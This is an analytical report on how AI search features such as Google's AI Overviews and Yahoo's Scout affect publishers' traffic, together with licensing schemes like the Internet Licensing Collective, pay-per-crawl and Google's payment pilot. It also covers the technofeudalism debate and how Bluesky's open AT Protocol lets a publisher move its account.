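In May 2026, Google went further. Besides the "explore new angles" section at the end of answers, it placed more links directly beside the text they support. On desktop, it added a preview showing the website's name or the page's title, because it had found that people hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. It also began showing excerpts from forums and social media and labeling links to publications the user subscribes to. Budaraju (2026) reports in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click links with that label, but Google gave no number.

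On 15 October, six days before Lanzone spoke, Google promised clearer links and more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) quoted the company as saying that links within answers would now appear "higher up in responses more frequently" and that those at the end would get pictures and a "more clickable design". Google was also expanding its carousels of recent articles to more languages and places. *Google adds more inline links across AI Search, tests publisher profiles* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) pointed out that Google did not reveal how many links its answers contained, how much that number had grown or how often people clicked on the new placements.

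Some of these links will help publishers less than others. One of the October tests puts official websites in a section at the top of some answers, which is useful to a passport office but could draw attention away from a newspaper's guide to renewing a passport. Another makes the names of creators and publishers clickable on video results in AI Mode, but those links lead to profiles on Google. Some of the clicks from the May changes will go to forums and social networks. Google could therefore send more visitors to the web without sending many more to publishers.

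Subscription labels and Preferred Sources, a feature that highlights websites a user has chosen, mostly help publishers that people already know. Google said the number of people using Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold since the start of 2026, but it didn't give the total. Small sites that people used to discover through search gain little from either feature, although small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic.

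Website owners can now see their clicks from Google's AI features, but a change in click-through rate would be a poor test of the new links. If Google doubled the number of links in its answers and total clicks rose by half, the average click-through rate would fall by a quarter, even though publishers were getting more visitors. Clicks per answer would be a better measure, but individual publishers don't have that figure, which Google does.

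### How many clicks the links would have to recover

According to the April figures from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an overview reduced organic clicks from 61 to 38 per 100 searches, so new link designs would have to add 23 clicks per 100 searches to restore the old level.

If Agarwal and Sen's later figure of 8% refers to pages with an overview, only about three of the 38 remaining clicks went to sources cited in the overview. Citations would have to attract 26 clicks, almost nine times as many as now. The table shows what smaller improvements would achieve, assuming clicks on ordinary results stay the same and overviews appear on 42% of searches, as in the experiment.

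| Clicks on citations per 100 overviews | Share of lost clicks recovered | Remaining loss on searches with an overview | Remaining loss across all Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (now) | 0% | 38% | 16% |
| 6 | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| 9 | 26% | 28% | 12% |
| 15 | 52% | 18% | 8% |
| 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A new design that doubled the clicks on citations would be impressive, but it would barely change a publisher's total traffic. Even five times as many clicks would recover only about half of the loss.

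The starting point of three clicks is uncertain. If the 8% refers to clicks from all searches, including those without an overview, citations already get about ten clicks per 100 overviews and would need to get 33, a little over three times as many. Members of the Pew panel hardly ever clicked on citations, which supports the lower starting point.

But the target of 26 is probably too low, because better citations would take some clicks from the ordinary results below them. A parent who clicks on the newspaper's name in the overview might otherwise have scrolled down and clicked on its headline. If a third of the new clicks came from such people, citations would need to add about 35 clicks per 100 searches instead of 23.

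The first ordinary result also received about 23 clicks per 100 searches when the extension hid an overview above it. Together, the new links would have to add as many clicks as that result got without an overview, and from users who had already read an answer.

### Prominent links and complete answers

More prominent links would probably send more readers to publishers, because links near the top of a results page get the most clicks. Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links "substantially more prominent" and testing designs that preserve a realistic path to the original page.

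The AI Mode group in their experiment had no list of ordinary results, but it also clicked almost as often as people who saw an overview. People evidently click on links inside an AI answer when they have no others. But many of those clicks probably came from people who wanted a particular website, so they don't show that someone who has just been given a full explanation would click as readily.

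Better links would mainly bring back readers who want more than the answer contains, and nobody has measured how many of the 23 lost clicks came from them. The lost visits don't seem to have been unusually brief, but their length doesn't show whether the readers wanted more than one fact. Some may have needed that long to find it. Others may have found things on the page that they hadn't searched for, and a link that promised such things might bring them back.

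To send more readers back to publishers, an AI company would probably have to leave something out of the answer. It could give the parent the closing date and say that the newspaper lists the new school for each street, with a link to the list. The parent would then have a reason to click that highlighting a link can't provide. Snippets in ordinary search worked in much the same way.

Users may prefer a rival that tells them everything. Google's *Just ask anything* reports that people in the company's own tests preferred an experience that flows into a conversation, and that users can now ask a follow-up question in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. A company that gave shorter answers would be going against that preference and could lose users. Publishers could then get fewer visits from it, even if each remaining user clicked more often.

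In the experiment, removing overviews altogether did not measurably lower satisfaction or the number of searches, which suggests that Google could make some answers less complete without driving many people away. But most participants hadn't noticed the change, and users might react differently if they saw an answer stop short and knew that ChatGPT would finish it.

Google also has a growing financial reason to keep people in its AI answers. *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* (Olson, 2026), published by Bloomberg, reported that in June 2026 Google was preparing ads that would appear in AI answers and could include a chat agent, so a customer might never visit the advertiser's website. The longer a user stays in the conversation, the more chances Google has to show such an ad. In this respect, its advertising plans work against its link changes.

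### Whether Yahoo can influence Google and OpenAI

Lanzone told Search Engine Land at the launch that Yahoo wanted to set an example of how AI search should treat its sources. He argued that licensing could never support every publisher, so traffic had to be part of any solution.

So far there is little sign that larger companies are following Yahoo's example. Google made its December 2025 changes before Scout launched, and had promised them months earlier. In late November 2026 Google changed a button on its home page so that users can switch between ordinary search and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, noted the resemblance to Pivot Search, which Yahoo had announced about two weeks before. Google may have copied Yahoo, but two weeks is a short time to design and release such a change. The button also makes AI Mode easier to reach, so it could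 reduce clicks to publishers even if the idea came from Yahoo.

Yahoo calls itself the third-largest search engine in the United States, but it has little power to attract Google's users. Lanzone himself said that "nobody chooses" Yahoo over Google to search, Search Engine Land reported. People search on Yahoo because they are already there to read email or check a share price. Users seem unlikely to leave Google for Scout's links, since publishers benefit most from them, so Google will probably face little pressure to copy them.

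OpenAI has even less reason to react. When Scout launched, OpenAI relied mainly on subscriptions and had only just announced that it would test ads. Subscribers pay for useful answers, and a competitor's more generous links don't obviously make ChatGPT's answers less useful. Links might still help OpenAI if they made people trust ChatGPT more, which is one of the benefits Yahoo claims for Scout.

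Yahoo's example could have more influence as evidence. Google can reasonably argue that nobody knows whether an AI search product can send many readers to publishers and still keep its users. Yahoo is well placed to test this. It could randomly show some users full answers and others shorter answers with the same links, then publish how often each group clicked through to other publishers and how often they came back to search again. If the shorter answers brought many more clicks and few people stopped using Scout, publishers and regulators could ask Google to adopt that specific design.

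## How publishers can be paid when nobody visits

When readers are satisfied with the AI answer, better links earn a publisher nothing, but a licence fee still can because the AI company pays to use an article whether or not anyone opens it. Lanzone has argued that licensing could never support every publisher, but in November 2026 Yahoo agreed to pay into a scheme open to publishers of any size.

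### The Internet Licensing Collective

Yahoo's agreement is with the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that sells AI companies access to the work of many publishers at once. The collective launched on 12 November with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Scout is its first licensee.

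Until then the organisation was called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a format websites can use to state their terms for AI companies. The collective's *RSL 1.0 specification* (2025) extends robots.txt so that a publisher can, for example, stay in ordinary search results but refuse AI search. Digiday pointed out that, like robots.txt, the format works only if AI companies respect it. The collective's job is to negotiate with those companies and collect the money.

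The model comes from music. A radio station pays a blanket licence fee to ASCAP instead of negotiating with every songwriter whose work it plays. ASCAP, an American organisation, keeps part of the money to cover its costs and passes the rest to songwriters and music publishers. John Boyden, the RSL collective's head of partnerships, used the same comparison in Veseling (2026), *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*, and said an AI company could sign one deal instead of 100,000.

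Publishers join for free and choose which licences to accept. 久遠 (2026) reports in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* that they can keep any deals they already have with AI companies. Boyden said a publisher could join one month and leave the next. The AI company pays one fee for access to everything the participating members offer, a collection 久遠 puts at billions of pages.

The fee depends on the licensee's revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, told Guaglione that this lets new companies start cheaply and pay more as they grow. He said the fee is based on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Yahoo earns from Scout, but he would not give the amount.

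To divide the money, the collective needs a record of what Scout did with each publisher's pages. A newspaper can see its name under an answer, but it can't see when Scout read its article and left it out of the answer, so the payout has to rely largely on Yahoo's own logs. The power to audit those logs therefore matters as much as the payout formula. Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* that SPUR, a separate publishers' coalition, has published a standard for tracking how AI companies use content. Such a standard could make the logs easier to check.

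The collective's rules then weight each use by whether an AI product retrieved the content, based an answer on it or displayed it, and by whether the answer credited the publisher, Guaglione reported. A publisher whose article Scout used only to check a fact might get less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results that carried its name. The collective keeps no more than 10% for running costs, according to 久遠, and the rest goes to publishers.

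### A worked example

Suppose Yahoo pays $1 million for a month in which Scout writes 300 million answers. The fee and the weights below are invented, but the number of answers is close to Scout's average so far. After 10% goes to costs, publishers have $900,000 to share.

A parent asks Scout why the school is closing. Scout quotes and cites the local newspaper's explanation, then checks the closing date against a regional news site that it doesn't mention.

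| | Regional site (fact check) | Local newspaper (quoted and cited) |
|---|---|---|
| Points for retrieval | 1 | 1 |
| Points for display | 0 | 3 |
| Points for citation | 0 | 2 |
| Total points per answer | 1 | 6 |
| Payment for 100,000 such answers | $43 | $257 |

The payments assume that the average answer that month also generated seven points, which makes each point worth about 0.04 cents.

People Inc. earns roughly 10 cents from a visit. At that rate, the newspaper's $257 is worth about 2,600 visits. The newspaper gains from the arrangement only if fewer than 2.6% of the people who saw those answers would otherwise have opened its report.

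For publishers as a whole, the fee would probably be too low. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 23 per 100 searches. If Scout's answers had the same effect, publishers would need about 2.3 cents per answer to make up for the lost visits, and the invented fee gives them 0.3 cents. Yahoo would have to pay nearly $8 million a month instead of $1 million. These estimates are rough because many of the lost clicks would have gone to shops and forums, and visitors from search may be worth less than 10 cents each.

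Giving the most weight to displayed content makes sense, since an answer that shows the election results in full leaves the reader little reason to visit the publisher. Paying something for retrieval is also reasonable. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by the marketing firm AirOps, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its answers. Pachal argues that the other 85% still have value, because uncited pages can shape an answer and may help answer the next question.

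A blanket fee also differs from the royalty on each use that the RSL Collective had promised earlier in *Fair pay*. Yahoo would owe more royalties each time Scout used an article, but under a blanket fee, extra uses only change how publishers divide the same sum. If Scout answered twice as many questions without earning more, the newspaper's payment per answer would halve.

### Individual deals

Until now, most of the money has come from contracts between one AI company and one publisher. The largest known example is OpenAI's reported agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). That averages more than $12.5 million a quarter, a substantial sum compared with the $18 million profit News Corp's News Media division made last quarter, though some of the money presumably goes to *The Wall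 Street Journal*, which is outside that division.

No intermediary takes a cut of a direct deal, and a publisher paid a fixed fee knows in advance what it will earn. At People Inc., which has a deal with Microsoft, licensing was the only reason digital revenue grew in the third quarter.

Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026 and found that they were becoming less likely to cover training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers increasingly sell the use of their work in AI answers instead. This could be better for news organisations, because a model needs new articles to answer questions about each day's events, while a company that has finished training on an archive may see little reason to pay for it again.

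Few publishers are offered AI licensing deals. The Reuters Institute reported that OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest, and Google a handful more. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, called News Corp's contract good business but an exception. He said in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expected licensing to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves".

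AI companies may also be making fewer offers. Pachal cites a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a media consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Neither gives a count of new contracts, so this is only an impression, but it fits the companies' incentives, because once they have licensed one major newspaper in a country, a second one that covers the same events adds less.

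Some publishers have sued instead. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by November, US newspapers had sued the browser and search company Brave Software, and Canadian publishers had sued Anthropic.

### Payment per crawl

Publishers too small to get a deal with OpenAI can instead charge AI companies each time their crawlers request a page. TollBit, one of the first companies to offer this, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. Cloudflare's version lets a website set a price of at least $0.001 per page. Cloudflare then bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share and passes on the rest.

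Publishers can easily check per-crawl charges, because each charge matches a request in their own records. But at the minimum price, a million requests bring in only $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. If a crawler keeps a copy of a page, the AI company pays once, however many answers it later generates from that copy. Rijo reported that Cloudflare has not said which crawlers pay.

Suppose AI Overviews have cut a site's Google visits from 100 to 84. Google crawls 4.9 pages for every visitor it sends, so it would have copied about 410 of the site's pages in the same period. At the minimum price of 0.1 cents per page, Google would pay the site 41 cents, while the 16 lost visits would have earned about $1.60 in advertising. A price of 0.4 cents per page would cover the loss, but Google could respond by crawling less often and reusing its copies.

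Brokers such as Exa crawl the web and sell what they collect, often to AI developers. Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, the same as Cloudflare's minimum price. If a publisher charges much more, developers may buy its articles from a broker instead, and the broker might pay the publisher nothing. Jonathan Roberts, the chief innovation officer of People Inc., complained to Pachal that these businesses "do not create things, they resell things."

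Publishers can charge only the crawlers they can stop. People Inc. sees tens of thousands of different bots a day and blocks all but 38. The *Financial Times* found that a single trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. A small publisher would struggle to detect scraping like that, and even more to charge for it.

Interest is now moving to payment per use. Cloudflare began paying publishers for content that contributes to an answer in July 2026, with the small AI companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners, Pachal reported. Cloudflare may also still be running payment per crawl, because an industry guide published in November listed it as a limited test.

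### Google's pilot and other marketplaces

The largest technology companies are also setting up their own ways to pay publishers. Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces where publishers offer content to AI developers. Google has avoided the large fixed payments that OpenAI made and is testing what it calls an "AI contribution pilot".

In a pilot program, Google pays participating websites when their content contributes "significantly" to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or its Gemini app. Website owners see a monthly amount in Search Console, where Google also reports their search traffic, and can leave the program at any time (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Google told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot was at an early stage and meant to help it learn how to reward high-quality content.

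Google was paying about 100 publishers for AI answers by late September, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Rijo (2026), *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year. Another, which joined later, had received between $50,000 and $60,000, and several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

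That is tiny compared with the likely losses. If a site gets a third of its visits from Google and AI Overviews reduce those by 16%, it loses about 5% of all its visits. If its advertising income falls by the same percentage, a payment of 0.1% replaces about a fiftieth of the lost income.

The participants don't know how Google calculates the payments, which change from month to month without explanation. According to Google's help pages, content earns money only if it shapes the answer while the model is writing it. A page that only confirms a fact earns nothing, and neither does one that Google links after the answer is complete, so a newspaper could appear as a source under thousands of AI Overviews without being paid for any of them.

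| Scheme | The company copies an article | An answer uses it only to check a fact | An answer draws on it heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per crawl | Pays for each copy | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Nothing until an answer uses it | Small share of the fee | Larger share, especially with a citation |
| Google's pilot | Nothing | Nothing | Pays if Google considers the contribution significant |

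Leeds said at the collective's launch that the internet "doesn’t need another black-box payment experiment", apparently criticizing Google. His scheme has clearer rules for dividing the money, but Google could do far more for publishers if it chose to, because it has many more users than Scout. Several larger publishers have refused to join Google's pilot, hoping for a better offer. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione suspect that the pilot exists mainly to strengthen Google's legal position.

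In June 2026, Google was also seeking publishers' permission to do more than use their articles in answers, as part of a test of AI features in Google News. The broader permissions could include training its models, according to MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026). A publisher that is short of money might accept. It should probably charge separately for training, since it can later stop Google from using new articles but can't remove old ones from a model already trained on them.

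### The estimate of 15% to 35%

On the day the collective launched, Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishers' businesses, estimated that publishers could receive 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue through collective licensing. It said this market could be larger than display advertising in the United States within three years.

Guaglione reported that Mather combined the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with an economic model based partly on scaling laws. These are formulas that predict how much an AI model improves when it learns from more data. Mather presumably used them to estimate how much worse the companies' AI models would be with less of publishers' content, and treated part of the companies' revenue as the value of that content.

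The estimate is weak partly because it relies on scaling laws, which describe training, while Yahoo's licence pays for the use of articles in answers. Fewer individual deals now cover training. A formula about training data also can't measure the value of a morning report on the school to someone who asks about it that afternoon.

An ingredient's value is also a poor guide to its price. A restaurant can't open without water, but it doesn't pay the water company a third of its revenue. AI companies would lose a lot if all publishers withdrew together, but very little if one did. To charge close to the full value, the collective would need the power to withhold most of the web's good content at once, which it won't have while its members can make their own deals and leave at any time.

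OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money from programmers and businesses whose work has little to do with publishers' articles, and they would surely resist sharing that income. The three-year forecast also depends on their revenue growing quickly. Mather's customers are publishers, who benefit from a high estimate in negotiations.

Even a 35% share of revenue might not make up for the lost visits. If publishers need 2.3 cents per answer, an AI search product that pays them 35% of its revenue would have to earn about 7 cents per answer, and one that pays 15% would have to earn about 15 cents. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked on about two ads per 100 searches. At that rate, a product funded only by such ads would need to charge advertisers $3.30 to $7.70 per click. An insurance company might pay that, but advertisers on a recipe search probably wouldn't.

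Boyden had earlier called licensing a "$100 billion opportunity". If he meant $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $290 billion to pay it at Mather's highest rate and $670 billion at the lowest. The estimate is best read as what publishers might ask for, and how much they can get depends on who signs licensing deals.

### Why large AI companies might stay out

So far only Yahoo has signed, and it already had ties to the collective. In April the collective listed Yahoo among the publishers it represented, and a Yahoo employee sat on the committee that developed its licensing format, according to the RSL Collective's *RSL Standard*. If Yahoo's own news pages take part, some of its fee may come back to it. Yahoo's signature shows that the contract is workable, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would accept one.

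AI companies have an obvious reason not to pay for content, since paying gives them higher costs than competitors that take it for nothing. Radio stations pay ASCAP because they could be sued for playing music without permission, but courts have yet to settle whether AI answers need a licence. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, is asking a judge to rule that ChatGPT must obey the licences of the pages it fetches (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Such a ruling would give the collective much more to sell.

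Leeds and Boyden can reply that a licence already saves thousands of negotiations and lowers the risk of lawsuits, and that it could give access to pages publishers now block. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, have agreed to use the collective's format to check crawlers. A licence is worth more if they can reliably block unlicensed companies from more pages.

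Publishers are also becoming better organised. *The New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and *The Economist* joined SPUR in October, and the coalition now has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). But the freedom to make separate deals, which attracts publishers to the collective, also weakens it, because OpenAI could sign contracts with the ten members it needs most and ignore the other 2,990.

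### What small publishers might receive

Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* describes a market with a few large deals at the top, a growing layer of marketplaces below them, and a majority of publishers that receive nothing. The collective is the most serious attempt to get that majority paid, but it can't pay them much with Scout as its only customer.

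Suppose Scout earns one cent per answer, which is another invented figure. At 10 million answers a day, its revenue would be about $37 million a year. Even if Yahoo paid at the rates in Mather's estimate, publishers would share $5.5 million to $13 million. Split equally among 3,000 members, that is $1,800 to $4,300 each per year, which wouldn't pay for a reporter.

The collective won't divide the money equally. Its members in April included Reddit and Wikipedia, which both have answers to a wide range of questions. Pachal cites a study of 1.4 million prompts in which ChatGPT used Reddit heavily for background on a subject but rarely credited it. If Scout works similarly, paying for retrieval could send a large share of the money to Reddit, whose users aren't paid for what they write.

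A local newspaper has an advantage because it may be the only source for a question about its town. But few people ask such questions, so it will still earn little under a formula based on use. The collective could set a minimum payment or give original reporting a higher weight, but larger members would then have to accept less.

Collective licensing can grow into a significant source of income. One British scheme pays publishers more than £50 million a year for uses of their work, Digiday reported, although its representative said nobody could yet calculate what AI would add. The payer's revenue matters more than the share it offers. The AI company ProRata offers publishers half of its answer engine's revenue, according to the News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing Program*, but publishers will receive little if that revenue is small.

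### What a fee doesn't replace

A fee doesn't bring the newspaper the subscriptions, newsletter sign-ups and reader data that a visit can. Yahoo learns what the reader wanted to know, but the newspaper may learn only that Scout used its article. At the rate in the invented example, Scout would have to quote and cite a newspaper about 4,000 times a month to replace the revenue from one average USA TODAY Co. subscriber.

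A few cents might be fair compensation for a lost visit if a publisher relies on advertising, but it is a much worse exchange for a newspaper that needs to turn some search visitors into regular readers. Manafy found media executives increasingly concerned with direct relationships with their audience, because search has become a less reliable way to find new readers (*Four forces shaping digital media and the leadership this moment demands*, 2026).

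Publishers could cover part of this in a contract by asking AI companies to report which questions led to their articles, or to show a newsletter sign-up beside an answer that relies heavily on one source. Some newspapers would value either of these more than a slightly higher fee, though they still wouldn't have the reader's full attention, as they do when someone opens the article.

Licence income could also make publishers dependent on the companies that took their readers. Google can already change a site's traffic by changing its search results. If it also supplied a tenth of the site's income under a formula nobody else can see, the site's newsroom would have another reason to worry about offending Google in its reporting.

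The collective offers some protection, because its members help write the rules and no publisher has to deal with an AI company alone. But all its income depends on Yahoo, its only licensee. With ten licensees of similar size, it could bear the loss of any one. Publishers would still need their own readers when the contracts came up for renewal, because a newspaper that could survive without the fee could turn down a bad offer.

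## Rose Wang's criticism of platform control, and what open protocols change

Links and licence fees both leave publishers dependent on the companies that control how readers find them. At the summit, Rose Wang called this dependence "technofeudalism", a word from a debate among left-wing economists about what large platforms do to the businesses that have to use them. Her answer is an open protocol, a set of public technical rules that lets separate services exchange accounts, posts and links. In principle, a publisher could then leave a platform without losing its audience there.

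### What "technofeudalism" means

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, did the most to popularise the word. In *Technofeudalism*, a video essay based on his book, Varoufakis (2024) argues that capitalism rested on markets and profit, and that digital platforms have marginalised both. He sees sellers on Amazon in much the same position as feudal peasants, who worked land that a lord controlled and gave him part of what they produced. The sellers supply the goods, but Amazon uses an algorithm to decide which shoppers see them, and it keeps up to 40% of the price. He calls this share "cloud rent", where rent means income from controlling access to something other people need.

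Shopping centres also charge for access to customers. In Wired's interview *Welcome to the age of technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis replied that a shop pays a fixed rent and keeps the gains when it sells more, whereas Apple takes 30% of every App Store sale. But many shopping centres also take a share of sales, so he makes a better argument in the video essay, which is that two people looking into a shop window see the same goods, while Amazon's algorithm chooses what to show each of them. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (2025), Varoufakis compares such algorithms with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency.

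The French economist Cédric Durand makes a more careful version of the argument. In *Scouting capital's frontiers*, Durand (2022) concedes that the resemblance to medieval Europe is "distant and incomplete". His claim is mainly about how platforms earn money. A dominant platform controls how people find and deal with one another, so he considers its income closer to a road toll than to the price of a product. Its position also reinforces itself, since a search engine with more users collects more data, which improves its results and attracts more users.

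Wang's use of the word doesn't commit her to either man's politics. Varoufakis wants people to own the platforms' machines and algorithms collectively, while Wang helps run a company that competes with the platforms. Conservatives use the term too. The columnist Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), likens the owners of technology companies to the barons who confronted King John.

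### The objection that this is ordinary capitalism

In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that the comparison with feudalism misdescribes the companies. A feudal lord, he writes, took part of the peasants' output by legal right or the threat of violence, and had little reason to make their work more productive. A company that could live on rent would not need to spend as much on research and development as Google's parent company, Alphabet, which spent $27.5 billion in 2020, up from $16.6 billion in 2017.

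Morozov argues that Google makes a product, quick access to a vast amount of human knowledge, which it gives away while selling its users' attention to advertisers. He compares Google with the music service Spotify, which also gives many users free access and shows them ads. Spotify spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018 and was still losing money in 2020, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. The crucial difference, he argues, is that Google doesn't pay for the pages it indexes. He adds that Google doesn't own them either, so a competitor with enough money could index them too.

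Durand accepts that platforms invest and can lose their position, as MySpace did to Facebook, but he thinks much of the investment serves to extend their control. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Durand (2025) points out that feudal lords also spent heavily on fortifications and wars to outdo one another. He also argues that the cost of technology holds back other industries, citing weak private investment and slowing productivity growth in Europe and the United States. That evidence is less persuasive because, as he acknowledges, finance, inequality and government policy also affect investment and productivity.

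Morozov seems right that Google is a capitalist company that makes something people want. But Durand's point about tolls doesn't depend on the word "feudal". A company can invest, compete and make a good product, and still charge for a route that other businesses can't avoid.

### Two readings of a newspaper's position

A newspaper pays Google no money for its ordinary search listings. On Durand's reading, it lets Google copy its articles in return. Google can also demand more without negotiating, as it did when it introduced AI Overviews. Newspapers could hardly leave, because a business can all but disappear from the internet when Google removes its links, as Varoufakis writes in an essay that Globeistan reposted as *The age of cloud capital*.

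Morozov sees Google as a manufacturer that gets its main raw material free. If so, the newspaper's problem is mostly about price, and Google would look more like Spotify if it had to buy licences. Morozov has little sympathy for the sellers of such licences. He thinks the music labels are the ones living off rent in Spotify's business, and publishers that managed to charge Google would presumably do the same.

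Competition may not help the newspaper much on either reading. ChatGPT has become a serious alternative to Google, which supports Morozov's view that these markets remain open to newcomers. But ChatGPT competes by answering questions fully, so the newspaper can lose visits to both. A licence fee would raise the newspaper's income but wouldn't give it another route to readers, which Wang's proposal is meant to provide.

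### Wang's case for an open network

In London in June, Wang said that "the way the world is online is very feudal" and that the problem went beyond what monopoly law covers, according to City AM's *Bluesky bets on the end of X and Meta’s social media grip*. She was talking mainly about social networks, where a new owner can change the rules overnight. In April, she said that journalists came to Bluesky because other networks were limiting their reach, and that many platforms show posts with links to fewer people (Semafor's *How Bluesky earned its reputation*, 2026).

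There is good evidence for both complaints. Elon Musk appeared to confirm that X gives posts with outside links less prominence, Sherwood News reported. Facebook's referrals to publishers fell by three-quarters, from 1.5 billion in March 2020 to 369 million in December 2024, according to Press Gazette. They fell largely because Meta chose to favour users' posts over publishers' pages, and recovered by 29% after it changed its approach to political content.

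Bluesky could make similar decisions one day. Wang responds that users shouldn't have to trust the company. In a broadcast interview transcribed in Grabien's *Bluesky COO*, she said Bluesky had built its network assuming that the company itself "might be a future adversary". If someone bought Bluesky and ruined it, users could take their data elsewhere.

Twitter's history shows why a promise of openness would not be enough. Twitter encouraged other companies to build on its service in its early years but later closed much of that access under commercial pressure, Mike Masnick wrote on his site Techdirt. Meta also promised to connect its network Threads to an open protocol, ActivityPub, then put the work into "maintenance mode" as Threads grew, Techdirt reported in August 2026. Masnick sits on Bluesky's board, so he has an interest in contrasting it with Twitter and Meta. Bluesky is still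 looking for a way to make money and could come under the same commercial pressure.

### How the AT Protocol works

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which divides a social network into parts that different organisations can operate. A local newspaper could use Bluesky to post a link to its report on a school closure.

1. **Identity.** The newspaper's account has a permanent identifier, a string of letters and numbers that stays the same wherever the account goes. It also has a readable name, which can be the newspaper's own web address.
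2. **Storage.** The post goes to the newspaper's personal data server, which holds everything the account publishes. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about a network for astronomers, explains that one such server holds a user's data for every app on the protocol.
3. **Distribution.** A relay collects new posts from all the servers and sends them out as a continuous public stream, known as the firehose.
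4. **The app.** Bluesky's app uses the stream to build the timelines people read. Other companies can build their own apps from the same stream, and anyone can create a feed that selects and orders posts differently.

On X, one company controls all four. The separation makes it easier to start a competitor, because a new app can launch with existing content. City AM gives the example of Skylight, a video app built by two developers, which opened with videos Bluesky users had already posted. The protocol now has about 6,000 projects besides Bluesky's app.

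To leave Bluesky, the newspaper copies its data to another server and changes the record attached to its identifier to point there. Its readers' follows keep working without any action by the readers, because they refer to the identifier, not the server. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists easy switching between providers as one of the network's design goals.

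An email newsletter already gives publishers much of this freedom, because email is an open protocol too:

| What the newspaper has | Leaving X | Leaving Bluesky's servers | Changing newsletter provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its name | Stays on X | Moves | Moves, if it uses its own web address |
| Old posts or issues | It can keep a copy | Move with the account | It can keep a copy |
| Followers or subscribers | Stay on X | Remain connected | Move as a list of addresses |
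| Prominence | Lost | Each app decides | Each email service decides |

The last row matters most if a platform acts against a publisher. If Bluesky's app hid the newspaper's posts, moving to a different server wouldn't make them visible there again. Readers would have to change apps to see them, and many probably wouldn't do that for one newspaper. The protocol lets the newspaper keep its followers, but it can't make an app show them the newspaper's posts.

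### How much still depends on Bluesky

Bluesky runs the default data servers and the default relay, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network. It also manages users' cryptographic keys by default, which saves people from a task most would find confusing. But moving an account requires a key, so users who haven't added their own recovery key need Bluesky's cooperation to leave. Few are likely to add one before they have a reason to distrust the company.

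It is unclear what share of accounts now use independent servers, but it is probably small because most people keep default settings. Projects such as Blacksky and Eurosky are building alternatives, and *The Astrosky Ecosystem* argues that users could move to them and continue in a copy of the app if Bluesky became hostile. A few thousand accounts could probably move easily, but if Bluesky failed suddenly, other organisations would need the money and computing capacity to take in as many as 44 million.

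Being able to leave could still protect publishers even if few of them do. Bluesky has less to gain from demoting links, for example, if another company can offer the same posts in an app that doesn't. This protection depends on how many readers would switch. A newspaper that wants to rely on it should add its own recovery key now and keep a backup of its data.

### How many readers Bluesky sends to news sites

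The most encouraging figures date from late 2024, when many people were leaving X. Maher (2024) reported in *Bluesky already delivering more referral traffic than X for some publishers* that Guardian Australia got more visits from Bluesky in its first week there than from X in any week of 2024. According to EMARKETER's *Bluesky surpasses Threads and X as a referral traffic source*, EUobserver, a small news site, received 3,800 visitors from Bluesky, where it had 3,300 followers, and 1,320 from X, where it had 203,000. It therefore got about 180 times as many visitors per follower from Bluesky as from X. Some of its followers on X had presumably stopped using their accounts, but a difference that large also fits the complaint that X hides links.

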